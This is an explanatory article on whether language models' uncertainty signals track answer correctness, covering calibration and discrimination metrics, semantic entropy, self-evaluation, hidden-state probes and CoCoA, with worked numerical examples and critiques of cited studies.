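# Does a language model's uncertainty track the correctness of its reasoning, and does this hold in specialised science?

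## What would it mean for a model's uncertainty to track correctness?

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. People now ask these models questions in biology, chemistry, physics and medicine, and the answers are fluent whether they are right or wrong. Uncertainty quantification is the branch of research that tries to give each answer a number for how likely it is to be wrong. This number is called an uncertainty signal, and it can come from the probabilities inside the model, from how much repeated answers vary, or from the level of certainty stated in the model's output. The same number is called a confidence when it is reversed so that a higher value means the answer is more likely to be right, usually on a scale from 0 to 1.

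The claim that a signal tracks correctness is less definite than it looks, because "correct" has more than one sense and so does "track".

### From token probabilities to an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and a formula known as the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

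$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ is a setting. A low value piles the probability onto the top-scoring tokens and a high value spreads it out. The program draws one token at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and starts again with the longer text. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, write as

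$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T_y} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $T_y$ is the number of tokens in the response.

Because a model samples its answers at random, it can give different answers to the same question. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of sotorasib, a cancer drug. A model asked for the drug's target under identical instructions sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. Different strings of tokens can also make the same claim, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do. So the probability of a string can differ from the probability that the model makes the claim, which can in turn differ from the probability that the claim is true.

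The last of these gaps matters most. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) describes an assumption that much of the field makes tacitly. Under this assumption, called sampling faithfulness, the share of samples that give an answer equals the model's degree of belief in that answer. Even if this holds, sampling does not guarantee that answers given 60% of the time are right 60% of the time, so these frequencies have to be tested against answers whose correctness is known before anyone relies on them.

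Many current models also write a reasoning trace, which is step-by-step text before the final answer. The program draws the trace's tokens in the same way as any others, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones, so a mistake in the second step becomes part of the input for the rest. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering*, give this as a reason to test science questions separately. A physics problem may require recalling a formula, picking out the relevant variables and solving several equations, and an error at any point carries through to the end. They argue that most methods for estimating uncertainty treat it as a property of single predictions and do not account for how it accumulates.

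### Three senses of "correct"

A grader can check whether a model's final answer is right, whether each step of the trace is true, and whether the steps support the answer. An output can easily pass some of these checks and fail others. Suppose the question is whether blue whales are mammals. A model might reason that everything that lives in the sea is a mammal and blue whales live in the sea, so blue whales are mammals. The answer is right and follows from the steps, but the first step is false. A model might instead reason that blue whales live in the sea and eat krill, so they are mammals. Both steps are true and the answer is right, but the steps give no reason to believe it. Neither trace is sound, because a sound trace must have true steps that support its conclusion.

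Lee and Hockenmaier's (2025) survey, *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, similarly distinguishes groundedness, which is agreement with the facts in the question, from validity, which is the absence of errors in the inference. A step that gives the year of Einstein's death as 1965 is ungrounded if the question gives it as 1955. The step is invalid if earlier steps give his birth year as 1879 and his age at death as 76, because these add up to 1955. The survey also uses coherence and utility as criteria. A step that adds 42 to 16 is incoherent if no earlier step explains the 42, and a step has utility if it helps to reach the right answer.

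In deductive problems, true steps that entail their conclusion cannot lead to a false one, so a wrong answer shows that something in the trace failed, but a right answer does not show that the trace was sound. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) points to test questions that a model can answer from memory without reasoning, such as one that describes a fallacy and offers four names for it. Familiarity can also let a model skip the reasoning that a question would otherwise require. A model that has seen three school mathematics problems of some type may have to work out the fourth, while one that has seen ten thousand can complete the next from the pattern, and both get the same mark.

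In the empirical sciences, good reasoning can lead to a wrong prediction. For example, true statements about a drug and a signalling pathway may make an experimental result likely without guaranteeing it.

Almost every published figure on uncertainty concerns only the final answer, because checking an answer against a key is quick, whereas judging a reasoning trace requires someone qualified to read it. A high score on the measures below is therefore evidence about final answers. Separate evidence is needed to show that uncertainty also tracks whether the reasoning is sound.

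### Calibration and discrimination

The measures use a confidence $c_i$ and a label $y_i$ for each of $N$ answers, where $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

A signal is calibrated if, among all answers with confidence $v$, a fraction $v$ are right, for every value $v$ that occurs. To measure departures from this, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and compare the observed accuracy $\text{acc}_b$ of the $n_b$ answers in each bin with their average confidence $\text{conf}_b$. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap:

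$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b \rvert$$

The root-mean-square calibration error, RMSCE, squares the gaps first and so gives more weight to large ones:

$$\text{RMSCE} = \sqrt{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,(\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b)^2}$$

Discrimination is the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones, whatever the numbers are. Its usual measure is the AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet: draw one right and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one has the higher confidence. The AUROC is how often the bet wins, with ties counted as half:

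$$\text{AUROC} = P(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(c^{+} = c^{-})$$

Here $c^{+}$ is the confidence in the right answer and $c^{-}$ is the confidence in the wrong one. A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - y_i)^2$$

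A more practical measure is the accuracy that remains after a user withholds the least certain answers. If $S_k$ is the set of the $k$% most confident answers, then

$$\text{Accuracy@}k\% = \frac{1}{\lvert S_k \rvert}\sum_{i \in S_k} y_i$$

*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), for example, reports it for the top 10, 25 and 50%. A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate against the share of answers kept.

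Some uncertainty signals have no upper limit, such as perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the model. Müller and colleagues note that these signals can't be used directly in a calibration measure, because a perplexity of 14 has no corresponding accuracy that it should match. They can still be used to rank answers.

To see how the measures behave, suppose a model answers 100 questions, half of them easier than the rest. It gets 90% of the easier half right and 50% of the harder half, for a total of 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones. Signal A is 0.9 on the easier half and 0.5 on the harder half. Signal B is 0.7 on every question. Signal C is 0.99 on the easier half and 0.95 on the harder half.

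| Signal | Confidence, easier / harder half | ECE | RMSCE | Brier | AUROC | Accuracy on the most confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 / 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 | 90% |
| B | 0.7 / 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 70% on average |
| C | 0.99 / 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 90% |

To calculate A's AUROC, we compare each right answer with each wrong one, which gives 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs. In 45 × 25 = 1,125 of them, the right answer is from the easier half and the wrong one is from the harder half, so A ranks the right answer higher. In another 45 × 5 + 25 × 25 = 850, both answers are from the same half and tie, which counts as half a win. The AUROC is therefore (1,125 + 425) / 2,100, or about 0.74. Signal C ranks the answers in the same order, so it has the same AUROC, although its ECE is ½ × 0.09 + ½ × 0.45 = 0.27.

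Signal B is the constant predictor, the standard objection to using calibration as the only criterion. Matta and colleagues make it the first of their two arguments, and *CALIBER* (2026) gives the same warning about ECE. A signal that always reports the model's overall accuracy puts every answer in one bin, where average confidence equals accuracy by construction. Its calibration error is therefore zero, but it cannot tell a user which answer to doubt. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) describes the opposite case, in which a signal whose confidence never rises above 0.001 can have a perfect AUROC, though a user who took its values literally would reject every answer.

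Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense conclude that ranking is less useful than calibration once a model is in use. That seems backwards to me for signals like these, or at least too hasty. Someone with signal C and a few hundred graded answers can find out that "0.99" corresponds to 90% accuracy and "0.95" to 50%, then relabel the two values to get signal A. Relabelling can't turn B into A, because B never separated the halves. Calibration does add an estimate of how many errors remain among the unchecked answers, which ranking alone can't provide.

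The Brier score mixes the two properties, as *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) observes. When all answers in a bin share one confidence, the score splits exactly into two terms:

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\text{acc}_b(1-\text{acc}_b) + \text{RMSCE}^2$$

The first term shrinks as the signal sorts answers into groups that are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. The sum is 0.170 + 0.105 = 0.275 for signal C and 0.210 + 0 = 0.210 for signal B. C therefore scores worse than B, even though C sorts the answers well and B does not sort them at all.

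Measured calibration error also depends on the choice of bins and the sample size. With ten equal-width bins, both values of signal C fall into the top bin, and its RMSCE drops from 0.32 to 0.27 even though the signal is the same. Small samples tend to raise the measured error. In a bin of 25 answers with a true accuracy of 70%, chance alone moves the observed accuracy by about 7 percentage points on average, so even a perfectly calibrated signal would show an ECE near 0.07.

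In real models, too, one property can improve while the other gets worse. Matta and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-70B with a version further trained on human preferences, measuring confidence as the share of samples that agreed. The RMSCE improved from 0.365 to 0.325, but the AUROC fell from 0.591 to 0.498, which is chance level. They used only 200 questions per task, so these figures give only a rough estimate of the size of the change.

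### Calibration belongs to a signal and a set of questions

Matta and colleagues' second argument, which bears directly on specialised science, is that calibration depends on the questions used to measure it as well as on the signal. A signal can have no calibration error on the whole set of questions but a large error on part of it. Suppose the easier half of the questions in the example are physics and the harder half are biology. Signal B still has an ECE of 0 overall, but it is 0.2 too low in physics and 0.2 too high in biology.

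Their own proof uses a more extreme subset, the questions that the model gets wrong. Accuracy on those is zero, so any confidence above zero is an error. This is true but proves little, because nobody can identify those questions without the answer key, and every imperfect signal fails on them. Dividing questions by topic or difficulty matters more in practice, because a user does know whether a question is about biology. Multicalibration is a stricter standard that requires calibration within every group on a fixed list. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProbabilityBench* that a predictor that always reports the base rate is calibrated overall but may not be calibrated within each group.

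Discrimination also depends on the questions. When only physics questions are counted, signal A's AUROC falls from 0.74 to 0.5, because it reports 0.9 for all of them. Its higher AUROC came entirely from separating an easy subject from a hard one. A benchmark that mixes school and graduate questions can inflate a signal's AUROC in the same way, which would not help a chemist whose questions are all hard. Similarly, the relabelling that corrects signal C holds only for the mixture of questions that supplied the graded answers.

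### Do the numbers behave like probabilities?

Matta and colleagues propose a test that needs no answer key in the final comparison. It uses MuSiQue, a collection of questions that require several facts in succession, of the type "In which city was the director of this film born?" They put two-fact questions to Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, a reasoning model, drew 16 answers to each, and took the share of the most frequent answer as the confidence. Then they supplied the first fact, the director's name, and asked only for the second. Getting both facts right cannot be more probable than getting the second right once the first is known:

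$$P(A \cap B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A) \le P(B \mid A)$$

Confidence was nevertheless lower on the logically easier version for 31% of the questions. In smaller runs on five other models, the rate was between 14% and 40%, with standard errors of roughly 7 to 9 percentage points.

Matta and colleagues suggest that the model may have no coherent set of beliefs, or that the share of samples may not reflect those beliefs accurately. Chance is another possible explanation, because with 16 samples, two equal underlying shares will often come out in the wrong order. They reply that violations do not fade as the number of samples grows, but the violation they tracked was sensitivity to rewording, which is a different test. A drop in confidence can also be coherent. For example, a model may be sure who the director was and know that person's birthplace. If it is told that the director was somebody else,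 about whom it knows little, it should become less certain of the director's birthplace. The 31% is therefore best taken as the share of cases that need explaining.

Confidence that the model stated in words broke the rule on only 4.9% of questions, but this was because the values were so close to 1 that they had little room to differ. On 1,500 short factual questions, the share of agreeing samples had an RMSCE of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.83, while the two signals based on the model's rating of its own answer had RMSCEs of 0.70 or more and AUROCs below 0.60. A signal can therefore rank answers well but still be unreliable in calculations. Multiplying the confidences of two steps to estimate the chance that both are right gave a result that differed from the model's confidence in the whole by 0.26 on average.

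### Lack of knowledge and open questions

A model can be uncertain because it lacks knowledge (epistemic uncertainty) or because the question leaves more than one outcome open (aleatoric uncertainty). *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses the standard example of aleatoric uncertainty, a fair coin. No further training would let a model predict the next toss with better than 50% accuracy.

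In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) wrote 539 questions in three versions each: one with a single right answer, one with several acceptable answers, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War," and one missing a detail needed to answer it. They tested 16 uncertainty signals on five models and scored each signal by how much accuracy improved as they discarded the least certain answers. A score of 0 is equivalent to discarding answers at random, and 1 to discarding them in a perfect order. Every signal did best on the questions with one right answer. When several answers were acceptable, the leading signal's score fell from 0.64 to 0.39, and the score for the confidence that models state in words fell from 0.61 to 0.26.

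If $N$ answers are equally good, a well-informed model gives each a probability of about $1/N$, so its measured uncertainty is high even though any of those answers would do. Ambiguous questions produced the opposite error. The models settled on one reading, almost never asked what the user meant, and showed less uncertainty than on questions they got wrong. Goloburda and colleagues counted any direct answer to an ambiguous question as an error, so part of the fall in scores on those questions reflects the marking rule. A user can sometimes tell the cases apart by supplying the missing detail. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) found that uncertainty dropped sharply after clarification on the questions its method had labelled ambiguous.

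Predictions about the world carry uncertainty that rewording the question cannot remove. Dai and colleagues built simulated cases in which they know the exact probability of each outcome given what the model can read. One case describes a scientific paper with an 86% chance of acceptance. Even the best possible predictor, which would predict acceptance with 86% confidence, would be wrong about seven times in fifty papers with that description. With real data, we usually see only one outcome per question and cannot see the probability behind it. When a single confident prediction fails, we therefore cannot tell whether the model lacked knowledge or the less likely outcome happened.

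## How is uncertainty measured in a language model?

A language model passes its text through a stack of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, at every token. Multiplying the last layer's hidden state by a matrix learned in training gives the scores $z_i$, and the softmax turns these into token probabilities. Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Meta-Cognition, but Need a Good Lens*, count hidden states, scores and probabilities as the model's internal states. Some uncertainty signals use these states, while others use only the finished text. Many commercial services return only text, so signals of the first kind can't be used with them.

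### Token probabilities, perplexity and token entropy

The simplest measure of uncertainty uses the probability of the whole response, $p(y \mid x)$, written as either $1 - p(y \mid x)$ or $-\log p(y \mid x)$. Both forms rank responses in the same order. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) explain in *CoCoA* that if we draw a second response from the same model and count a loss of 1 if it differs at all from the first, the expected loss is $1 - p(y \mid x)$. This is the probability that the model would produce a different string of tokens, including one with the same meaning.

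Perplexity corrects for length by averaging over the $L$ tokens of the response:

$$\text{PPL}(y) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

Perplexity measures how predictable the text was to the model, token by token. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1/0.9, or about 1.11, whether the response has ten tokens or a thousand.

Both signals use only the probabilities of the tokens that the program drew. Token entropy also takes account of the alternatives. At position $t$ it is

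$$H_t = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and the usual signal is the average of $H_t$ over the response. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose the drawn token had a probability of 0.5. If a single rival had the other 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 nats, but if fifty rivals had 0.01 each, it is 2.65. Perplexity is the same in both cases. Entropy measures how open the choice of the next token was, and an exact calculation needs the probability of every token in the vocabulary.

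These signals require almost no extra computation, because the model already computes the probabilities. However, they describe only one response. Vashurin and colleagues point out that the probability of a meaning is spread over all the ways of phrasing it, so a single response gives no estimate of the total.

### Answer frequency and semantic entropy

Answer frequency uses repeated sampling. A program draws $N$ responses to the same question, extracts the final answer $a_i$ from each, and calculates the share that give answer $a$:

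$$f(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

When the model writes a reasoning trace $r$ before its answer, this share estimates the total probability of arriving at $a$ by any route:

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\,p(a \mid r, x)$$

Nobody can list all the possible traces, but sampling makes that unnecessary. Sampling also captures variation between traces, which the probability of the answer token in a single trace does not measure. After a trace that leads to KRAS G12D as the target of sotorasib, the token for G12D may have a probability of 0.99. After a different trace, the token for G12C may have the same probability. Each probability measures how well the answer fits the text before it.

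The result depends on the temperature. If the program always takes the top-scoring token, every sample should be the same and the frequency is 1 for any question. Studies therefore usually sample at a higher temperature, often 1.

Answer frequency works when a program can easily tell whether two answers match, as with numbers or multiple-choice letters. Semantic entropy extends the idea to free text. To calculate it, researchers sample several responses, group those that mean the same, and take the entropy of the groups (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024, *Semantic Entropy Probes*). Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced the method in a 2023 paper, and the study by Farquhar and colleagues that used the sotorasib example is the later journal version.

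One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two responses go in the same group only if each entails the other. "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12C" entails "sotorasib targets KRAS", but the second doesn't entail the first, so they go in separate groups. A second model, trained to judge entailment, compares each new response with the existing groups and starts a new group when none fits.

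If the groups are $C_1, \dots, C_K$, the semantic entropy is

$$H_{\text{SE}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p(C_k \mid x)\log p(C_k \mid x)$$

where $p(C_k \mid x)$ is the total probability of all responses with that meaning. The easiest way to estimate it is to count. If $c_k$ of the $N$ samples fall into group $k$, then, as Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) write in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*,

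$$\hat{H}_{\text{SE}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{c_k}{N}\log\frac{c_k}{N}$$

The formula printed by Kossen and colleagues divides by the number of groups instead of the number of samples. This must be a mistake, because the groups' shares would then usually add up to more than 1. Other versions weight each group by the probabilities of its responses, with or without a correction for length, so two papers can report different semantic entropies for the same ten samples.

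### An example with ten samples

Suppose ten answers to the question about sotorasib name G12C six times, G12D three times and G12V once. The answer frequency of G12C is 0.6, and the semantic entropy is

$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.306 + 0.361 + 0.230 \approx 0.90 \text{ nats}$$

Other splits give these values:

| How ten samples divide | Frequency of the most common answer | Semantic entropy (nats) |
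|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.6 | 0.90 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 1.23 |
| Ten different answers | 0.1 | 2.30 |

The second and third rows have the same answer frequency, but the entropy is higher when the minority answers are scattered. Each answer has its own frequency (0.6, 0.3 or 0.1 in the example), but the question has a single entropy. A user who received G12V would therefore see the same entropy of 0.90 as one who received G12C.

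Neither calculation uses the correct answer. If the model had named the wrong target, G12D, six times and G12C three times, the figures would still be 0.6 and 0.90. Ten samples that all name G12D have a frequency of 1 and an entropy of 0, as do ten that all name G12C. Both signals measure how much the model's answers vary, so they indicate errors only to the extent that its answers vary more when it is wrong than when it is right.

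Published entropies are comparable only if the units match. An illustration in Podolak and Verma's (2025) *Read Your Own Mind* gives an entropy of 0.86 for five answers of "Cambridge" and two of "London". That figure is in bits, which use base-2 logarithms. The same split has an entropy of 0.60 in nats.

Estimates from ten samples are also imprecise. If an answer's true share is 0.6, the estimated share has a standard error of about 0.15. If a model gives a rival answer a probability of 10%, ten samples will miss it 35% of the time, and the estimated entropy will then be 0 although the true value is at least 0.33 nats. Ciosek and colleagues reduce this problem with a Bayesian estimate, which starts from a prior belief about how the probability divides among the possible meanings and updates it with the counts. In the basic form of their method, with three possible meanings and a flat prior,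 ten identical answers give an expected entropy of about 0.47 nats. The full method also uses the probability of each sampled response as a lower limit on the probability of its meaning, and it draws more samples for questions on which the estimate is still uncertain. It detected errors as well as the original procedure did, using 59% as many samples.

That saving matters because sampling takes most of the computation. Semantic entropy usually requires five to ten responses per question. If there are ten and all differ in meaning, they also require 45 pairwise comparisons, each in both directions.

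### Self-evaluation and verbalised confidence

Asking the model about its own answer takes less computation. Kadavath and colleagues described one version of this approach, P(True), in 2022. The prompt contains the original question and the model's answer, followed by a question about whether the answer is true or false. The measure is the probability that the next token is "True". The version Vashurin and colleagues tested requires one short extra prompt and access to the probability of one token.

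Kossen and colleagues use the name "P(True)" for a version whose prompt also contains worked examples, each with a question, an answer, several sampled alternatives and a mark for correctness. The examples are meant to show the model that varied samples often accompany wrong answers. This version needs a set of graded answers, so a "P(True)" result is hard to interpret without knowing which procedure produced it.

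In either version, the number is a prediction about the next word. It can reflect knowledge about the answer, but also a general tendency for "True" to follow such prompts. If that tendency were equal for all answers, it would harm calibration without changing how the answers rank, but if it varied with an answer's style or length, it would affect both.

Verbalised confidence is a percentage that the model states with its answer when the prompt asks for one. Measuring it doesn't require access to the model's token probabilities, so it works with any model that returns text, and it adds only a few tokens to the output. The model samples the digits like any other tokens, so the number can change from one run to the next. Podolak and Verma cite earlier work in which a model gave one answer with 100% confidence and, in another sample, a different answer to the same question with 95%, which cannot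 both be probabilities because they sum to more than 100%.

Researchers disagree about what a model's stated confidence percentage measures. Podolak and Verma contrast two views. In one, the model has a hidden estimate of its own reliability, and the percentage reflects it. In the other, the model has no usable estimate until it has written out alternatives, and the percentage summarises them. They tested this on DeepSeek-R1-32B, a reasoning model, by controlling the length of its reasoning trace. When the trace ended too early, their program added the word "Wait" and made the model continue. On 126 factual questions, about 200 tokens of reasoning raised the AUROC of verbalised confidence from 0.66 to 0.84, while accuracy hardly changed (51% against 53%).

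Podolak and Verma also gave the traces to a separate model, which produced confidences similar to DeepSeek's from the text alone. They conclude that DeepSeek had no hidden estimate to report. The evidence supports only the weaker conclusion that the trace contains most of the information in DeepSeek's stated confidence. A hidden estimate could still have shaped the trace, for instance by making hesitation more likely on questions that DeepSeek was about to get wrong.

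### Probes on hidden states

Researchers can look for a hidden estimate directly by training a probe, which is a small classifier that takes a hidden state as input. A linear probe computes

$$s = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

where $h$ is the hidden state at a chosen layer and token, $w$ and $b$ are learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a function that converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. An accuracy probe learns from answers that someone has marked right or wrong, and its output is an estimate of the chance that a new answer is right.

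Kossen and colleagues train their probes on semantic entropy instead. For each training question, they generate one answer by taking the top-scoring token at every position, and they store the hidden state. They then draw ten more answers at temperature 1 and calculate the semantic entropy. They split the questions into a high-entropy and a low-entropy group, using the threshold that keeps the values within each group as close together as possible. The probe learns to predict the group from the hidden state. Training requires no answer key, and the trained probe needs no extra samples for a new question, so it adds almost no computation. However, the user must have access to the hidden states, which usually means running the model oneself.

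The probe predicted semantic entropy from the hidden state at the end of the answer, and also from the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. The second result complicates Podolak and Verma's conclusion, because it suggests that some information about how much a model's answers will vary is present before any alternative appears in the text. The experiments used different models, so they do not contradict each other outright. Their findings could both hold if the information exists but has little influence on the percentage that the model writes.

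A semantic entropy probe predicts the uncertainty estimate that ten samples would have given, so if the model gives the same wrong answer every time, an accurate probe will predict low uncertainty. An accuracy probe could in principle detect such errors, because its training labels come from outside the model. But in Kossen and colleagues' tests, accuracy probes transferred less well than semantic entropy probes to new kinds of questions, and both types did worse than full sampling.

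Ma and colleagues also test Chain-of-Embedding, which measures how a model's hidden state changes from layer to layer and requires no training or labels.

### CoCoA: combining perplexity with consistency

Token probabilities describe one response in detail, and sampling shows how far the other responses differ from it. CoCoA, short for "confidence and consistency-based approaches", multiplies the two. Let $y_*$ be the response under evaluation, $y^{(1)}, \dots, y^{(M)}$ be $M$ further samples, and $s$ be a similarity score between 0 and 1. The formula in Vashurin and colleagues' paper is

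$$U_{\text{CoCoA}}(y_*) = u(y_*)\cdot\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(1 - s(y_*, y^{(i)})\right)$$

The factor $u(y_*)$ can be any uncertainty signal for a single response. The version most relevant to reasoning traces uses perplexity, so a trace has high uncertainty if its text was improbable and it differs from the other samples.

*Towards Label-Free Biological Reasoning Synthetic Dataset Creation via Uncertainty Filtering* (Stoisser, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) applies CoCoA to predictions about genes, but prints the constant as $2/k$, where $k$ is the number of samples, instead of $1/M$. This doubles every score without changing the ranking or which predictions are in the least uncertain 10%, but a fixed cut-off from one paper would be wrong for the other.

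A less visible difference concerns perplexity itself. Vashurin and colleagues define it in their text as an exponential, as above, but their appendix gives the formula without the exponential:

$$u_{\text{PPL}}(y_*) = -\frac{1}{L}\log p(y_* \mid x)$$

The average negative log-probability and its exponential, perplexity, rank responses identically when used alone, but can rank them differently when multiplied by a similarity score. If two responses have average negative log-probabilities of 0.01 and 0.50, the second is 50 times as uncertain as the first on the logarithmic scale, but only about 1.6 times as uncertain on the exponential scale (1.65 against 1.01). The similarity score therefore has more influence on the ranking when the exponential form is used. Anyone reproducing CoCoA needs to know which form the code uses.

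Vashurin and colleagues use decision theory to justify the similarity part. If the true answer were a random draw from the model's distribution, the average dissimilarity would be the expected loss from giving $y_*$. When the loss is all or nothing, the same argument leads to the probability of a response. But the premise assumes that the model's distribution is a good guide to the truth, which is what is in question. If all the samples match $y_*$, the average dissimilarity and the CoCoA score are both zero, even if the text is improbable or the answer is wrong.

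The paper also reports results for adding the two parts instead of multiplying them. On German-to-English translation with the model Mistral 7B, negative log-probability alone scored 0.451, its sum with dissimilarity scored 0.459, and their product scored 0.598, where 0 is no better than discarding at random and 1 is perfect. The sum may have scored only slightly higher than negative log-probability alone because dissimilarity cannot exceed 1, while a sentence's negative log-probability can be much larger and dominate the sum.

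Measuring similarity is also a weak point in science. Vashurin and colleagues use a general-purpose model trained to rate how alike two sentences are, and they warn that such measures may miss subtle errors. In the ten-sample example, a strict comparison would give the four minority answers a similarity of 0 to G12C, making the average dissimilarity 0.4. A model that scores "KRAS G12C" and "KRAS G12D" as nearly the same might give them a similarity of 0.9 instead, and the average dissimilarity would fall to 0.04.

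Sampling again takes most of the computation. Stoisser and colleagues generated nine traces for each example and compared one of them with the other eight. For 50,000 examples, they put the time on a graphics processor at 95 hours for the traces and 4.4 hours for the comparisons. Perplexity added nothing to this time because the program had kept the token probabilities. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that CoCoA may need too much computation where users need a quick response. A variant called CoCoA Light avoids the extra samples by training a small neural network to predict the average dissimilarity from a hidden state.

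CoCoA scores have no upper limit. The *Systematic Evaluation* study converts them to confidences between 0 and 1 by clipping and rescaling them across a dataset. Each confidence therefore depends on which other answers are in the dataset, and it must still be calibrated before it can be read as a probability.

### Why a long reasoning trace is hard to score

Products of probabilities shrink quickly with length. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer has a probability of 0.35, while a thousand-token trace has about $2 \times 10^{-46}$. The form $1 - p(y \mid x)$ is then practically 1 for every trace, so it can't distinguish between them. This already happens with outputs much shorter than a reasoning trace. Vashurin and colleagues tested a version of CoCoA that uses $1 - p(y \mid x)$ with Mistral 7B on XSum, a collection of documents with concise summaries. It scored 0.059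 on the same scale as before, close to the 0.051 for the similarity part alone, so the probability part added almost nothing. The version with $-\log p(y \mid x)$, which keeps the differences between tiny probabilities, scored 0.330.

Averaging solves the problem of length but mixes uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about the claim. For example, in one trace of 200 tokens, the token that decides between G12C and G12D has a probability of 0.5 and every other token has a probability of 0.99. In a second trace of the same length, the deciding token has a probability of 0.99, but ten other tokens have a probability of 0.5 because another word would have done as well, such as "so" for "therefore". The perplexity is 1.014 for the first trace and 1.045 for the second, so it is higher for the trace that is uncertain only about wording. Token entropy has the same defect.

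Grouping by meaning removes the effect of wording, but it depends on the second model that judges the meaning. Vashurin and colleagues suggest that any capable model will do for outputs of one or two sentences, while longer outputs may need to be compared piece by piece. Whole traces are harder to group because two traces rarely make exactly the same claims. If no trace entails another, ten samples form ten groups and the semantic entropy is 2.30 nats for every question, easy or hard. Similarity scores can have the opposite problem, because ten traces about the same gene may all score as similar even though they disagree about what it does.

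The common solution is to compare only the final answers. This makes answer frequency and semantic entropy usable again, but neither then measures whether the reasoning steps are sound. Other methods score each step separately, as Ma and colleagues do for mathematics problems.

### Which signals are internal?

Papers use "internal" loosely. For example, Stoisser and colleagues call a combination of perplexity and agreement between samples "model-internal" confidence. In the strict sense, based on Ma and colleagues' definition, a signal is internal only if its calculation uses hidden states, scores or token probabilities.

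| Signal | Internal? | Access needed | Work beyond generating one response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response probability, perplexity | Yes | Probabilities of the generated tokens | Almost none |
| Token entropy | Yes | Probabilities of the whole vocabulary | Almost none |
| P(True), simple version | Yes | Probability of one token | One short prompt |
| Linear probe | Yes | Hidden states | Almost none after training |
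| Answer frequency | No | Text | Several more responses |
| Semantic entropy from counts | No | Text | Several more responses and comparisons of meaning |
| Verbalised confidence | No | Text | A few tokens, or a longer trace |
| CoCoA with perplexity | In part | Text and token probabilities | Several more responses and one comparison for each |

The signals are divided more by the access they require than by what they measure. Answer frequency requires only text, but it estimates a probability that the model's internal calculations completely determine, and enough samples can make the estimate as precise as needed. Hidden states, however, may contain information that never affects the output. If a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, more sampling cannot reveal the error, but its hidden states might still differ from those behind a right answer.

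## Why should uncertainty be informative, and how does training change that?

Answer frequency and semantic entropy can reveal errors only if a model's answers vary more when it is wrong, and nothing in the design of a language model guarantees this. A base model is trained only to continue text, with no explicit reward for right answers or penalty for false confidence. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* why its confidence can be accurate anyway, and their explanation suggests which kinds of further training might make it less accurate.

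### Calibration as a by-product of predicting text

A base model learns by minimising cross-entropy loss, which is the average of $-\log p$ over the tokens that actually came next in the training text. Suppose that on some set of questions the model puts 70% of its probability on its favourite answer, counting all phrasings, but this answer is right only 60% of the time. A simple adjustment would improve the model: multiply the probability of every phrasing of the favourite answer by 0.6/0.7, and the probability of every other response by 0.4/0.3. The loss would rise by $\ln(0.7/0.6) = 0.154$ nats on the 60% of questions where the favourite is right and fall by $\ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.288$ nats on the rest. The average saving is

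$$0.4 \times 0.288 - 0.6 \times 0.154 \approx 0.023 \text{ nats per question}$$

A miscalibrated model therefore always has an improvement available, and training that keeps lowering the loss should eventually make it.

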